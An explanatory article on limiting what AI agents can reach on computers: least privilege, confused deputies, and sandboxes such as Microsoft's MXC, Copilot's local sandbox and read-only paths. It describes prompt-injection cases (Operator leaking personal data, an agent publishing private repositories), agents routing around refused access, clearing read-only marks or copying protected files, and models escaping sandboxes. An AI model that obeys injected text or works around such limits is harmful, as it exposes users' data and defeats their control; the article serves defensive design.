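# Read-only files and fine-grained permissions for AI agents on personal and company computers

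## What an agent on a computer can reach, and the idea of least privilege

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions on a computer, through tools, to complete a task. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter definition from the programmer Simon Willison, that an agent built on a language model "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Coding agents such as Claude Code work with a developer's files and command line. General assistants such as OpenClaw, an open-source program released in November 2025, also handle email, calendars and web accounts. Many agents run on the user's computer under the user's account, so they can reach nearly everything the user can.

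Permissions limit what an agent can reach. A company may want an agent to read a folder of contracts without changing it, or to fill in a spreadsheet without seeing the rest of the screen. In computer security, the general aim is called least privilege, and people in the field have pursued it since the 1970s with mixed success.

### From a sentence to the operating system

Pirch and colleagues trace how an agent like OpenClaw handles the request "Document the weather forecast for next week in a spreadsheet." The software around the model, which they call the agent runtime, first assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and anything the agent has stored about the user, such as a home town. The model then generates a structured reply that names a tool and its arguments, here a weather service and a place. The runtime parses the reply,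 calls the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. A later reply names a tool that writes a file. The loop stops when the model signals that the task is complete or when the runtime reaches its step limit.

The model itself has handled only text. Shivam (2026), in *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink*, makes the same distinction for models that people download and run at home. Such a model gets access to the disk through the tools that the agent software connects to it, not merely by running on the machine.

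To write the spreadsheet, a process (a running program) has to ask the operating system to open the file. The operating system has no record of the weather request. It checks which account the process runs under and whether that account may write to that folder. Common operating systems attach a list to each file of the accounts that may use it. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) wrote that they knew of no such system that treated individual processes as separate holders of rights. The operating system therefore treats a save by the agent the same as a save by the user, and allows both.

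An agent cannot always reach everything the user's account can. macOS protects some data with a further permission, Full Disk Access, which the user grants to an application. Some agents also start their commands inside a sandbox, an environment in which the operating system restricts what a program can reach. Alpert (2025), in *I don’t want AI agents controlling my laptop*, praises OpenAI's coding agent Codex for sandboxing commands by default. UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of course slides, describes the sandbox in Claude Code as off by default. The slides also warn against relying on rules in the agent software alone. A rule that stops the agent's file-reading tool from opening a folder does not apply to a command the agent starts, because the command runs as a separate process with the account's rights.

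### What the account covers

Separate accounts would create a real boundary, but Alpert remarks that in practice everyone does all their work under one. She sees no good way to give an agent access to everything on a computer except the password manager, the bank account, the file of Amazon cloud credentials and the API keys (passwords that programs use) stored in environment variables.

On an ordinary laptop, the account's rights cover saved credentials and the whole home folder, including downloads, synced cloud folders and files the user has forgotten. Developer tools often keep keys in plain files or in environment variables, which are settings that a new process normally inherits from the one that started it. An agent may therefore hold a key without having looked for it. A stolen credential is often worse than a stolen document because the thief can use it from another computer.

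Browser sessions are in effect credentials too. A website recognises a returning user by a token in the browser, so an agent that operates that browser is already logged in to the user's mail account. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, that depended on this. The user had asked the agent to look into an issue on GitHub, the code-hosting site. Hostile text there led the agent to a settings page on another site, where the user was logged in, and it copied personal details from that page to a page the attacker controlled.

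An agent on an employee's laptop can also reach files on company drives. Programs use a mounted network drive like any other folder, and the file server applies the permissions of the employee's login, so the agent can open whatever the employee can, which may include colleagues' work. Hosting the agent elsewhere doesn't necessarily narrow its access much. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) reports that agents in the cloud often inherit credentials, network access, the right to run commands, and permission to change shared databases and settings.

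Over-privilege means permissions an agent holds, or uses, beyond what its task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that works with GitHub through an MCP server. An MCP server is a program that offers an agent tools or data through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. If the user logs in with an older, broad type of access token, the assistant gets about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and all of them work on every repository the user can access. To summarise the open issues of one repository, the assistant needs only two tools, both read-only, so the rest of its access is over-privilege.

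### Least privilege and the confused deputy

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial on protecting data in shared computers, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) gave eight design principles. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer had published a narrower version a year earlier, which covered every program but only "privileged" users (quoted in Seamons's 2017 lecture slides). For an agent, the principle means a small permission scope (the resources it may use and the operations it may perform on each) that lasts only as long as the task needs it.

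Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for least privilege is that a program with few privileges can do little damage through "an accident or error". When fewer programs have privileges, there are also fewer that can interact badly and fewer to audit after a misuse. Two of their other principles apply to nearly every control for agents. A system should start from no access and add permissions, because a missing permission causes a refusal that someone soon notices, while a missing prohibition may go unnoticed for years. It should also check every access to every object. They offered all eight principles as warnings, not absolute rules.

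Practice falls far short of least privilege. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used 1% of the permissions they held, and a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed.

Part of the explanation is inherited authority, the access a program has only because it runs under a user's account. The more common technical term is ambient authority, which Miller and colleagues define as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a building whose doors have no keys and open for the right people. A Unix program that asks to open a file presents no credential for that file, and the request succeeds or fails. Miller and colleagues argue that a system cannot provide least privilege unless each running copy of a program can hold its own set of rights, smaller than the user's.

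Inherited authority is also a hazard when a program acts on someone else's request. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, could write to its home directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no authority to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing information was lost.

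The compiler drew authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its licence to write to its home directory, and it could not indicate which one a given write relied on. Hardy blamed this rather than the code that wrote the output, which was correct when written. A program in this position is called a confused deputy, because someone can trick it into using its authority for them. Hardy's remedy was to replace bare file names with capabilities. A capability identifies a file and authorises its use, so a user who has no right to the billing file has no such capability to give the compiler.

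### Why agents strain the older model

Software permission systems are designed for programs that stay more or less fixed. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of Android, where a developer builds an app for a set purpose and lists the permissions it needs, and an analyst can read the code to check whether the list is justified. An agent has no fixed program and no developer to list the permissions for each task. It works from the user's request, which may be followed by a different one a minute later. Suppose the user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, another code-hosting site, that the work is done. A tight policy would let the agent open that issue and write in the comment box, but do nothing else in the user's browser session. Then the user asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent now needs different permissions, and its context holds text from the page,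 which a stranger may have written. Wiping the context and working out a new policy is secure, but the agent loses what it had learned.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) explains that companies settled on looser permissions for people, based on job role, because no one could set up an employee's access anew for each task. This extra access is less of a problem when the holder works at human speed and is likely to pause before doing something strange. An agent can make many tool calls before anyone has looked at the first. The paper still suggests that per-task permissions could work for agents, because an agent's task arrives as text and software could compute the permissions when the task is assigned. Christodorescu and colleagues are less sure. People's requests are often underspecified, and they regard deriving a policy from a request,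 with untrusted text already in the context, as an open research problem.

Agents are valuable because they can improvise, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that this tempts developers to expose many tools and credentials at the outset. Some agents also choose more access than they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test across 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time, although a less privileged one would have sufficed.

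Reviewing permissions one at a time can also miss the danger. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that an agent may have the rights to read an output, transform it, write it elsewhere and trigger a workflow, and that each right can look harmless even when the sequence is not. An agent with no access to sensitive data may even have the right to approve access for someone else.

### Three sources of harm

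The controls have to meet mistakes, prompt injection, and agents that pursue a goal past their instructions. They make different demands on a limit.

A mistake happens when an agent misreads the request or the state of the machine and, for example, overwrites the only copy of a report. Even a crude control helps here, because neither the agent nor an attacker is trying to bypass it. If the folder is read-only, the overwrite fails with an error message. Saltzer and Schroeder were mainly concerned with this kind of harm.

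Prompt injection is text in a page, file or message that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, imagines a recruiter's system that scores CVs and a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, with no built-in boundary between them, and predicts what comes next. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". He doubts that this problem can be fixed the way classic confused deputies can, and he advises designers to rely more on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

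How much damage an injection can do depends on what the agent can access. Parkinson and colleagues mention a reported attack on the GitHub setup described above, in which text in a public repository steered an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing them. They argue that a token limited to reading the one repository would have prevented the attack, though the user's next task, fixing a failing build, needs a token that can write. Excess permission is not always the cause. Christodorescu and colleagues review eleven attacks on agents and identify a breach of least privilege in six, but a failure to control where information flows in all eleven.

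An agent may also go beyond its instructions in pursuit of a goal, with no attacker involved. It might be refused access halfway through a task and try another route, using whatever credentials it can find. Unlike an agent that makes a mistake, it is then planning around the limit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends least privilege partly to contain "compromised or misbehaving agents", and Parkinson and colleagues design their scheme on the assumption that the model itself may be an adversary. Permissions are useful here because nobody has to understand the agent's reasons. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential that the system never issued, however capable it becomes. But this argument applies only to what the agent really cannot reach, and an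 ordinary user account gives it access to a great deal.

An instruction in the prompt is not a permission, because it works only if the model follows it, and other text can change what the model does. Saltzer and Schroeder made a similar distinction in 1975, writing that safeguards against mistakes are often essential but have little value as protection if a user can deliberately bypass them. Pirch and colleagues found that OpenClaw-style agents usually keep security guidance in text files that the runtime feeds to the model, where later text can override it. The four agents they tested also checked file access, but each ran the check at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text.

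## How a written policy becomes an enforced limit

A limit that does not depend on the model consists of a policy and an enforcement point. The policy is a written set of rules, kept outside the model, that states an agent's permission scope. The enforcement point checks each request against the policy and allows or refuses it. A rule such as "the agent may read this folder but not change it" can give a lot of protection or very little, depending on where the enforcement point is. Developers usually put the enforcement point either in the agent's own tools or in the operating system.

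### Checks inside the agent's tools

Deep Agents, the software company LangChain's toolkit for building agents, checks file permissions in the tools. The developer writes a list of rules, each covering certain operations on certain paths. When the model calls a file tool, the toolkit applies the first rule that matches, so a broad permission overrides a narrower prohibition listed below it. If no rule matches, the toolkit allows the call. Saltzer and Schroeder advised denying access by default, and a developer who wants that has to add a final rule that denies everything.

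Checking permissions in the toolkit has some advantages. The toolkit receives each operation the model requests, so it can hold the call while a person approves, edits or rejects it. Developers can attach code that inspects the content of a write or limits how often the agent writes. Before deleting a folder, the toolkit checks everything inside and refuses the whole deletion if a rule protects any of it. An operating system receives the same deletion as a series of separate requests and might refuse one after it has allowed others.

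The rules apply only to seven built-in tools, which list, find, search, read, write, edit and delete files. LangChain states that they do not apply to tools the developer writes, tools from an MCP server, or sandboxes in which the agent can run any command. Like Claude Code's file rules, they do not control which files a command opens. If a developer tries to apply a path rule to files in such a sandbox, Deep Agents stops with an error, which keeps the developer from relying on a rule that would have no effect.

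This may be enough for an agent that has a few file tools and no command line. But coding agents do much of their work through commands. They run tests, install packages and write short scripts, and each of these can open files without going through a file tool.

### Checks by the operating system

A check by the operating system covers every process in the sandbox, whichever tool started it, and any further process that one starts. The sandbox gives the system something narrower to check than the user's account, and each of the main desktop systems has its own way of doing this:

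- On Windows, AppContainer gives a process a security identity of its own, separate from the user's. The process starts with almost no access, and the developer adds "capabilities", each of which grants one kind, such as connecting to the internet.
- On macOS, Seatbelt applies a profile to a process, which lists the operations the process may and may not perform.
- On Linux, Bubblewrap starts a process with its own private view of the system, which contains only the files and folders that the launching program has put there. Developers often add seccomp, a filter on the requests that a process can make to the kernel (the core of the operating system).

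These mechanisms have different settings and gaps, so a developer whose agent runs on all three systems would have to write and maintain three sets of rules. Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) is a policy format and software kit for running agents and their code in sandboxes. It is meant to let the developer write one policy, which MXC translates into each system's rules.

### How MXC applies a policy

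Microsoft's announcement of the stable release, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of a coding agent that has to update a website. The agent needs to read and write the site's repository. It may also need to read the production server's configuration to understand how the site runs, but it should not change that configuration. An agent might change a server setting to finish the task faster, and break the live site.

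The developer first writes a file in JSON, a structured text format, with the command to run and a policy on files, the network, and the screen and clipboard. An example in Microsoft's MXC repository runs one line of Python. Its policy makes the developer tools readable and the temporary folder writable, turns off outbound connections and ends the run after 30 seconds. In the website example, the developer would list the repository under read-write paths and the server configuration under read-only paths. The agent should have no access to anything else. The agent can't control the policy, so neither it nor the code it generates can add a path.

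The JSON file also names a type of container, which determines how the policy is enforced. Holmwood (2026) read the source code two days after Microsoft published it. His *MXC Internals* describes a single program that reads the file, picks the matching sandbox, translates the policy into that sandbox's terms, runs the command and returns its output. The same list of read-only paths might become part of a Seatbelt profile on a Mac and a set of folders in Bubblewrap on Linux.

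On Windows the translation takes more work. For the default type of container, MXC has three methods and uses the strongest one the computer supports. On recent versions of Windows, it passes the whole policy to Windows in one call, and Windows builds the sandbox. The next choice is to register each permitted path with a Windows service that mediates file access, but Microsoft's standard build left this method out in June. As a last resort, MXC adds an entry for the container's identity to the access list of each file or folder in the policy. This works because an AppContainer has its own identity, so Windows can distinguish the agent's command from the user's own program. Because this method changes permissions on the user's real files, MXC records every change, reverses the changes when the run ends, and checks for leftovers the next time it starts.

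When MXC sets up the container itself, it creates the command's process in a paused state, attaches the restrictions and only then lets the process run. The process gets a fresh set of environment variables instead of a copy of its parent's, so it doesn't inherit any keys stored there. The source code Holmwood read also contains firewall rules tied to the container's identity, so an address blocked for the container stays reachable for every other program on the computer.

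Suppose the agent runs a command that tries to edit the server configuration. When the command tries to open the file for writing, Windows checks the container's permissions and returns an error because the container may only read the file. MXC passes the error back to the agent software with the rest of the command's output, and the model receives it on the next turn of its loop. The model may then try to make the same change with a script or plugin, but Windows applies the same check to anything that runs in the container.

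This protection applies only inside the container, and developers choose what runs there. According to Microsoft, they can put a piece of generated code, a plugin, a tool, the software around the model, or the entire agent in a container. For coding agents, Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes running the agent in the user's session while its tool calls and code can run in containers. The agent's own process then still has its inherited authority, so a bug in that process, or a tool that works inside it, could do things that a contained command could not.

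### Process, session, Linux and micro-VM containers

MXC's stable release offered four types of container, ranging from a restricted process to a small virtual machine, according to Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi*.

A process container restricts one program and whatever that program starts, within the user's own environment. It works on Windows, macOS and Linux, through the three mechanisms above. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), the post that introduced MXC, recommends process containers for coding agents, because a developer is often waiting for the next command to finish. The contained process uses the same kernel as everything else on the computer, so a serious flaw in that kernel could undermine the sandbox even with a carefully written policy.

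A session container, available only on Windows, uses session isolation, which runs the agent under its own account with a desktop and clipboard separate from the user's. According to Holmwood, MXC has Windows create a new account for the agent, shares the folders in the policy with that account, starts a session, runs the program there and deletes the account afterwards. The new account cannot access the user's profile, the user's section of the Windows registry or secrets that Windows encrypts for that user. Microsoft recommends session containers for long jobs and for agents that need their own desktop.

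The agent's account starts without access to the user's folders, so the choice of which ones to share matters a great deal. Windows applied each grant to everything beneath the folder, so sharing a whole drive would have opened nearly all of it. In June the MXC code contained a filter that discarded requests to share drive roots, the Windows folder and a few other top-level folders. Its developers called the filter an "emergency mitigation" and wrote in a code comment that the proper fix belonged in Windows. Holmwood could not determine how much else on the computer the new account could reach, because that depended on a Windows component that Microsoft had not yet released.

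A Linux container suits agents whose tools exist only for Linux. It runs through the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), the part of Windows that runs Linux programs, and Holmwood lists it as a container inside WSL's small virtual machine. Microsoft made WSL containers generally available shortly before the stable release of MXC. Investigators can use Microsoft's security product, Defender for Endpoint, to see the process, file and network activity inside them, according to Help Net Security's *WSL containers are generally available on Windows* (2026).

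A micro-VM is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly. The agent's code runs on its own kernel, which the processor's virtualisation features separate from the host's. Microsoft added micro-VMs because research has shown that language models are getting better at escaping from sandboxes. Microsoft suggests using them for agents that process sensitive data or run untrusted code from outside. Micro-VMs have the best claim of any container type to withstand a capable attacker, but they are still experimental and among the least finished.

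MXC can also use Windows Sandbox, an older Windows feature that starts a complete, disposable copy of Windows in a virtual machine. Holmwood calls it the heaviest of the Windows options. Other products move the work off the user's computer. Microsoft's Windows 365 for Agents runs the agent on a cloud PC, and GitHub offers temporary Linux environments on its own servers. Moving an agent to the cloud keeps it away from the files on the user's computer, but someone still has to limit the credentials it carries.

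### Isolation against speed and compatibility

Stronger isolation generally takes more time and memory and reduces compatibility, but published measurements are scarce. Microsoft calls process isolation fast and lightweight, but its June post gives no figures. For Nanvix, one of MXC's two micro-VM systems, the developers claim about 100 milliseconds from launch until the code inside starts to run, and about 100 megabytes of memory, according to *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a set of personal notes that cites the project's documentation. The fast launch depends on a saved snapshot that exists only on Windows, so on Linux the virtual machine has to boot for every run.

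If a micro-VM does take about 0.1 seconds to start, the delay hardly matters for a test suite that takes a minute, but an agent that makes 1,000 short file searches, each in a new micro-VM, would spend 100 seconds on start-up. Ten micro-VMs running at once would use about a gigabyte of memory. Developers can avoid much of the delay by keeping one container open for a series of commands, but anything one command leaves behind will still be there for the next. When Holmwood read the code, only session containers could stay open this way.

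Working across a boundary can also slow an agent down after it has started. A program in a Linux container has to reach outside the container to use files stored on Windows. Microsoft says that WSL containers make this up to twice as fast. Help Net Security points out that this figure is a maximum and that Microsoft gives no test conditions, so it is a poor guide to the speedup on an ordinary project.

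Compatibility probably affects more people than speed does. Hyperlight, the other micro-VM system, runs a minimal operating system with a choice of language runtimes, such as Python or Node, so it would not suit an agent that needs a developer's usual programs. Even a process container can break familiar tools. GitHub's *Using local sandboxing*, the guide to the sandbox in its coding agent Copilot, describes a fault on Windows computers without the September 2026 update. PowerShell starts inside the sandbox but may report the wrong current folder, which causes Git commands that rely on that folder to fail.

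Who can use these controls also depends on their version of Windows. IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* reports that process containers work on suitably updated versions of Windows 11 from 24H2 onwards. Copilot's sandbox requires at least 25H2, because GitHub supports only the method in which Windows builds the whole sandbox. A company whose laptops run a suitably updated 24H2 can therefore run MXC in some form but not Copilot's sandbox.

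These faults affect security as well as convenience, because people tend to switch off a sandbox that keeps breaking their work. The strongest sandbox an agent can work in without constant exceptions may protect more than a stricter one that its user soon disables.

### From preview to stable release

Microsoft released the first preview of MXC at its Build conference in June 2026 and published the code under an open-source licence. The repository carried a prominent warning that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". A security boundary is a separation that should hold against someone trying to break it. Microsoft also acknowledged known cases in which the software kit generated policies that were too permissive.

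Some rules did not yet work on every operating system. On Windows, Microsoft did not support denied paths, which block access to a particular file or folder, or blocking outbound traffic or filtering it by host. On macOS, it did not support sending traffic through a proxy, an intermediary program that can check each connection. Holmwood found firewall code for host filtering in the Windows source, but Microsoft still listed the feature as unsupported. A developer who wrote a policy in June could therefore find that only part of it was enforced.

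The stable release came on 7 October 2026. According to the personal notes, Microsoft had removed the warning from the repository the day before. By then the documentation described denied paths as working on Windows. Where Windows cannot enforce them directly, MXC adds temporary deny entries to the files' access lists. According to the same documentation, sandboxed programs on Linux and macOS could reach the network only through the proxy, so a program that ignored it would get no connection.

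The macOS sandbox cannot allow or refuse connections by host name, address or port because Seatbelt has no such control, so the documentation recommends filtering host names at the proxy. Both micro-VM systems are still experimental. Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) reports that the features for managing containers across a company and for telling an agent's activity from an employee's were not yet available.

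People disagree about how far to trust the result. The notes point out that no sandbox changed when the warning disappeared, and still describe MXC as a guardrail against accidents, "not as a boundary against a determined attacker". Developers discussed the release on Hacker News, a technology forum, two days after it came out. One had almost no confidence in the code, because the documentation read as if a language model had been told to make things work no matter what. Another thought that setting up these sandboxes consistently is hard, and that developers who each build their own will do worse. An independent test would be better evidence than the removal of a warning, but Holmwood documented how Microsoft built the isolation and did not test it, so his walk-through cannot settle the question.

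Of the harms in the previous section, MXC therefore protects most convincingly against mistakes. It should also limit the damage from many prompt injections, because injected text cannot edit the policy. There is least evidence that it can stop an agent or attacker that deliberately looks for flaws in the sandbox.

### How Copilot divides the checks

GitHub Copilot combines tool-level and system-level checks. In June, GitHub (2026) announced a preview of Copilot's local sandbox, which is built on MXC. At that stage, the sandbox restricted the shell commands that Copilot ran. The stable versions of the sandbox and MXC later came out on the same day.

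Copilot's command-line program now runs most of its commands and tools inside the sandbox, including shell commands, MCP servers on the user's own computer and language servers, which are programs that analyse code for an editor. These run as separate processes, so the operating system can confine them. Other operations run in Copilot's own process, which the sandbox does not enclose. GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* gives web requests and connections to remote MCP servers as examples. The sandbox's network setting applies to these too, but Copilot's own code has to enforce it. The same would be true of limits on any file tool that reads or writes from within Copilot. Like LangChain's check, they would be reliable only if Copilot's code applied them correctly.

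Neither kind of check controls what happens on a remote MCP server. Copilot can refuse to connect to the server, but once it connects, a sandbox on the laptop can't restrict what the server does with its own data and credentials.

By default, a sandboxed command has much narrower access than the user does. It can write to the current working folder, temporary folders, Git's records and some caches. If the working folder is part of a larger repository, the command can read the rest of that repository but not change it. It can also read selected system and developer-tool folders, but it has no general access to the home folder.

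The network defaults are looser, with outbound internet access on because package installation and many other routine jobs need it. A command can therefore read the project's source code and also connect to the internet, and the file rules don't prevent it from doing both. IlSoftware.it argues more generally that protecting data an agent is allowed to read also requires controlling the agent's communications. Christodorescu and colleagues' review of attacks on agents suggests the same.

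GitHub protects some credentials by giving a sandboxed command a placeholder instead of the real token for Git or for GitHub's command-line tool. When the command connects to an approved address over HTTPS, a local proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token. If an injected instruction made the command send its token elsewhere, the attacker would get only the placeholder. Users can protect other environment variables the same way, but each one needs its own setting.

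GitHub lists several limits to this protection. It does not hide secrets in credential files, in variables the user has not selected, or in the login to a remote MCP server. Some tools do not work with the proxy, for example because they accept only certain server certificates. To use the proxy on Windows, users must allow local network access, which also lets sandboxed commands reach the private network.

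The operating system enforces the sandbox's limits, but users can approve exceptions. When the sandbox blocks a command, Copilot can show an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse that one command before it runs. If the user allows it, the command runs outside the sandbox with the real credentials from its environment. GitHub turns these prompts on by default, but users can turn them off.

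### Codex, Claude Code and OpenShell

Other coding agents use many of the same system features. OpenAI's command-line Codex uses Seatbelt on a Mac. Holmwood reports that on Linux it combines seccomp with Landlock, a kernel feature that restricts which files a process can open. IlSoftware.it lists Codex among the products that support MXC, but Codex's use of MXC on Windows could not be confirmed from the MXC repository or its documentation.

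Claude Code has permission rules for its tools and a separate sandbox for commands that the user has to turn on. It is due to support MXC later. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, also publishes a package called sandbox-runtime. This package uses the same macOS features as MXC but can limit connections to a list of approved domains, an option Simon Willison found missing from MXC. The comparison suggests that a careful developer can sometimes get more control from one operating system's own features than a common policy format currently offers.

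Anthropic chose stronger isolation for Claude Cowork, another of its agents. Holmwood reports that the whole agent runs in a Linux virtual machine on the user's computer, with a seccomp filter and a list of permitted network addresses. Because no part of the agent runs directly in the user's session, Cowork doesn't need to divide the work as Copilot does.

NVIDIA's OpenShell packages and runs agents that stay active for long periods. NVIDIA built the Windows version on MXC, which supplies the containers that restrict the agent. OpenShell therefore inherits both the protections and the gaps of whichever MXC container is chosen. The developers of Hermes Agent, an always-on agent, plan to use OpenShell and MXC in their Windows application.

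| Product | What the limit covers | Where the check happens | Stated limit or default | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Agents | Seven built-in file tools | The toolkit's own code | Does not cover custom tools, MCP tools or shell commands | LangChain |
| MXC process container | Every process in the container; files, network, screen and clipboard | AppContainer, Seatbelt or Bubblewrap | No filtering by host name or address in the macOS sandbox | *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)* |
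| Copilot, local sandbox | Most commands and tools | MXC for separate processes; Copilot's code for the rest | Internet access on by default | GitHub |
| Codex, command line | Code the agent runs | Seatbelt on macOS; Landlock and seccomp on Linux | Sandbox on by default, according to Alpert | Holmwood |
| Claude Code | File tools through rules; commands through a sandbox | The agent's code and the operating system | Sandbox off by default | UT Austin's slides |
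| Claude Cowork | The whole agent | A Linux virtual machine with seccomp | Network limited to a list of permitted addresses | Holmwood |
| OpenShell on Windows | Agents that run continuously | MXC containers | Depends on the container | Microsoft |

One developer in the Hacker News discussion asked why, with so many similar systems, the companies do not agree on a common policy model. Another replied that MXC, unlike OpenShell, has to work on several operating systems. Willison cautioned that any common layer can offer only what the system underneath can enforce. A company that uses one policy on Windows and Mac laptops therefore has to check what each system actually blocks.

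## Read-only files: what is blocked and what is not

"Read-only" can refer to four things: an attribute on a file, an entry in the file's access list, a setting on a mounted folder, or a path rule in an agent's policy. An agent that tries to save a file may get much the same error from any of them, but they differ in who can remove them, and so in how much they protect the file.

### Four kinds of read-only mark

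On Windows, the "Read-only" box in a file's properties sets the file's read-only attribute. macOS has a similar box labelled "Locked". Windows normally blocks programs from overwriting or deleting a file with this attribute, but any program with permission to change the file's attributes can clear it. That includes nearly every program that runs under the user's account.

An access-control entry is a line in the access list of a file or folder that grants or denies a named account certain rights. Linux and macOS also have permission bits, which are coarser and set rights only for the owner, a group and everyone else. A file's owner can normally change both, so if a user removes their own write access to a file, an agent running under the same account can restore it with one command. An entry for a separate agent account or a container's own identity is much stronger, because the agent then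 doesn't own the file and has no right to edit the list.

Mounting attaches a disk or folder to the tree of files that a program can see. Whoever sets up the mount can make it read-only, and the system then blocks every change made through it, whatever the file's own permissions allow. Making it writable again requires administrative control over that view of the files, which an agent in a well-built sandbox doesn't have. Holmwood describes how MXC maps folders from the user's computer into Windows Sandbox as read-only, while the user can still edit the same files outside the sandbox.

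A path rule is a line in a policy, and anyone who can edit the policy can change it. The rule has no effect until software enforces it through a mount, an access-control entry or a check inside a tool. jedi.be's *AI Can't Touch This* describes an early case, a lock in the coding tool Bolt.new that kept the agent from rewriting files such as specifications. One commenter also wanted softer labels, such as "avoid changes" and "refactor when possible", but these would be instructions that the model might not follow.

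A coding agent that gets "permission denied" may treat the message as another fault to fix and clear the file's read-only attribute, even without bad intentions. The policy file itself needs protection for the same reason. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, write-protects several of its own settings files, whatever the user's sandbox configuration allows. LangChain suggests read-only rules for company-wide policies that an agent keeps in its memory files, so that only the application's own code can update them.

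### A write, a rename and a deletion

Suppose an agent is allowed to read a folder of invoices but not change it, and a command in its sandbox tries to edit, rename and delete an invoice.

On Linux, Bubblewrap can make the folder appear in the sandbox's file tree as a read-only bind mount. When the command tries to open the invoice for writing, the kernel returns the error "Read-only file system", even if the user owns the invoice and its permission bits allow writing. Renaming the invoice within the folder or deleting it fails with the same error.

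If the agent tries to move the invoice to a writable folder, the original stays intact, but the agent gets a second copy that it can change. The kernel does not allow a file to be renamed from one mount to another, so the usual move command copies the file and then tries to delete the original. The copy succeeds, but the deletion fails.

Windows checks rights on each file. Holmwood found that when MXC falls back on editing access lists, it gives the container the rights to read, write, execute and delete on a read-write path, but only to read and execute on a read-only path. Windows checks the container's rights as well as the user's, so it refuses writes to the read-only path. Renaming and deleting require the right to delete, which the container also lacks. Copying the invoice elsewhere requires only permission to read it and to create a file at the destination.

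On Linux and macOS, an agent that can write to a folder could delete a read-only file in it and create a new one with the same name. Deleting a file means removing its name from the folder's list, so under ordinary permission bits, the kernel checks whether the account may write to the folder, not to the file. Shared temporary folders usually have an extra setting that prevents users from deleting each other's files.

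Windows lets a program delete a file if the program has the right to delete either the file itself or the contents of its folder. "Full control" of a folder includes the right to delete its contents, so a program with full control can delete a file in the folder even if it isn't allowed to edit that file. A read-only rule on the whole folder prevents this on both systems.

A check inside a tool can follow other rules. When the agent deletes a single file through LangChain's toolkit, the toolkit applies the first rule that matches the file, as it does for a write. The folder's rule matters only if it is that first match.

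### Updating one report from a folder of invoices

An employee keeps supplier invoices in one folder and monthly reports in another. She asks an agent to update the September report from the invoices. The agent has to read the first folder and change one file in the second. Computer scientists call a table of who may do what to which resource an access matrix, and for this task it is short:

| Resource | Employee | Agent's commands |
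|---|---|---|
| Invoices folder | Read, change, add, delete | Read |
| September report | Read, change, delete | Read, change, delete |
| Other reports | Read, change, add, delete | None |
| Her other documents | Read, change, add, delete | None |

With the field names from the example in Microsoft's June repository, the policy could look like this:

```json
{
  "version": "0.6.0-alpha",
  "filesystem": {
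    "readonlyPaths": ["C:\\Work\\Invoices"],
    "readwritePaths": ["C:\\Work\\Reports\\september.xlsx"]
  },
  "network": { "allowOutbound": false }
}
```

A working version would also list the programs that the agent runs, such as Python, as read-only. MXC's software kit has a function that collects those paths. If the sandbox enforces the policy correctly, six requests from the agent's commands would turn out as follows:

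| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoice 412 | Allowed | Its folder is on the read-only list |
| Correct the total in invoice 412 | Refused | The container may not write to that folder |
| Delete invoice 412 | Refused | The container has no right to delete there |
| Put new totals in the September report | Allowed | The report is on the read-write list |
| Open the August report to compare figures | Refused | The report is on neither list |
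| Copy a supplier's bank details into the September report | Allowed | The policy allows both the read and the write |

The August refusal may annoy the employee, but she can fix it by adding one read-only path. The last result is harder to fix with file rules, because the agent needs both permissions to do its job. The agent could also fill the September report with wrong figures or, where MXC uses the Windows access lists, delete it, so the employee still needs a backup.

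### Which rule wins

The agent can't open the August report because the policy denies access by default to any path its lists leave out. According to NVIDIA, OpenShell also blocks any path on neither its read-only nor its read-write list, although one setting automatically makes the agent's working directory writable. OpenShell rejects a policy that makes the entire file tree writable, and NVIDIA states that if a policy file on disk fails OpenShell's checks, a restrictive default replaces it.

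Denying by default is enough when the permitted paths are narrow. Explicit deny rules become useful when someone grants write access to a large folder but wants to protect part of it. Suppose the employee lets the agent write to the Reports folder, except for a subfolder called Final, which holds the reports her manager has approved. She writes one rule that allows changes in Reports and another that denies them in Final. Both rules match a file in Final, and products differ on which rule takes precedence.

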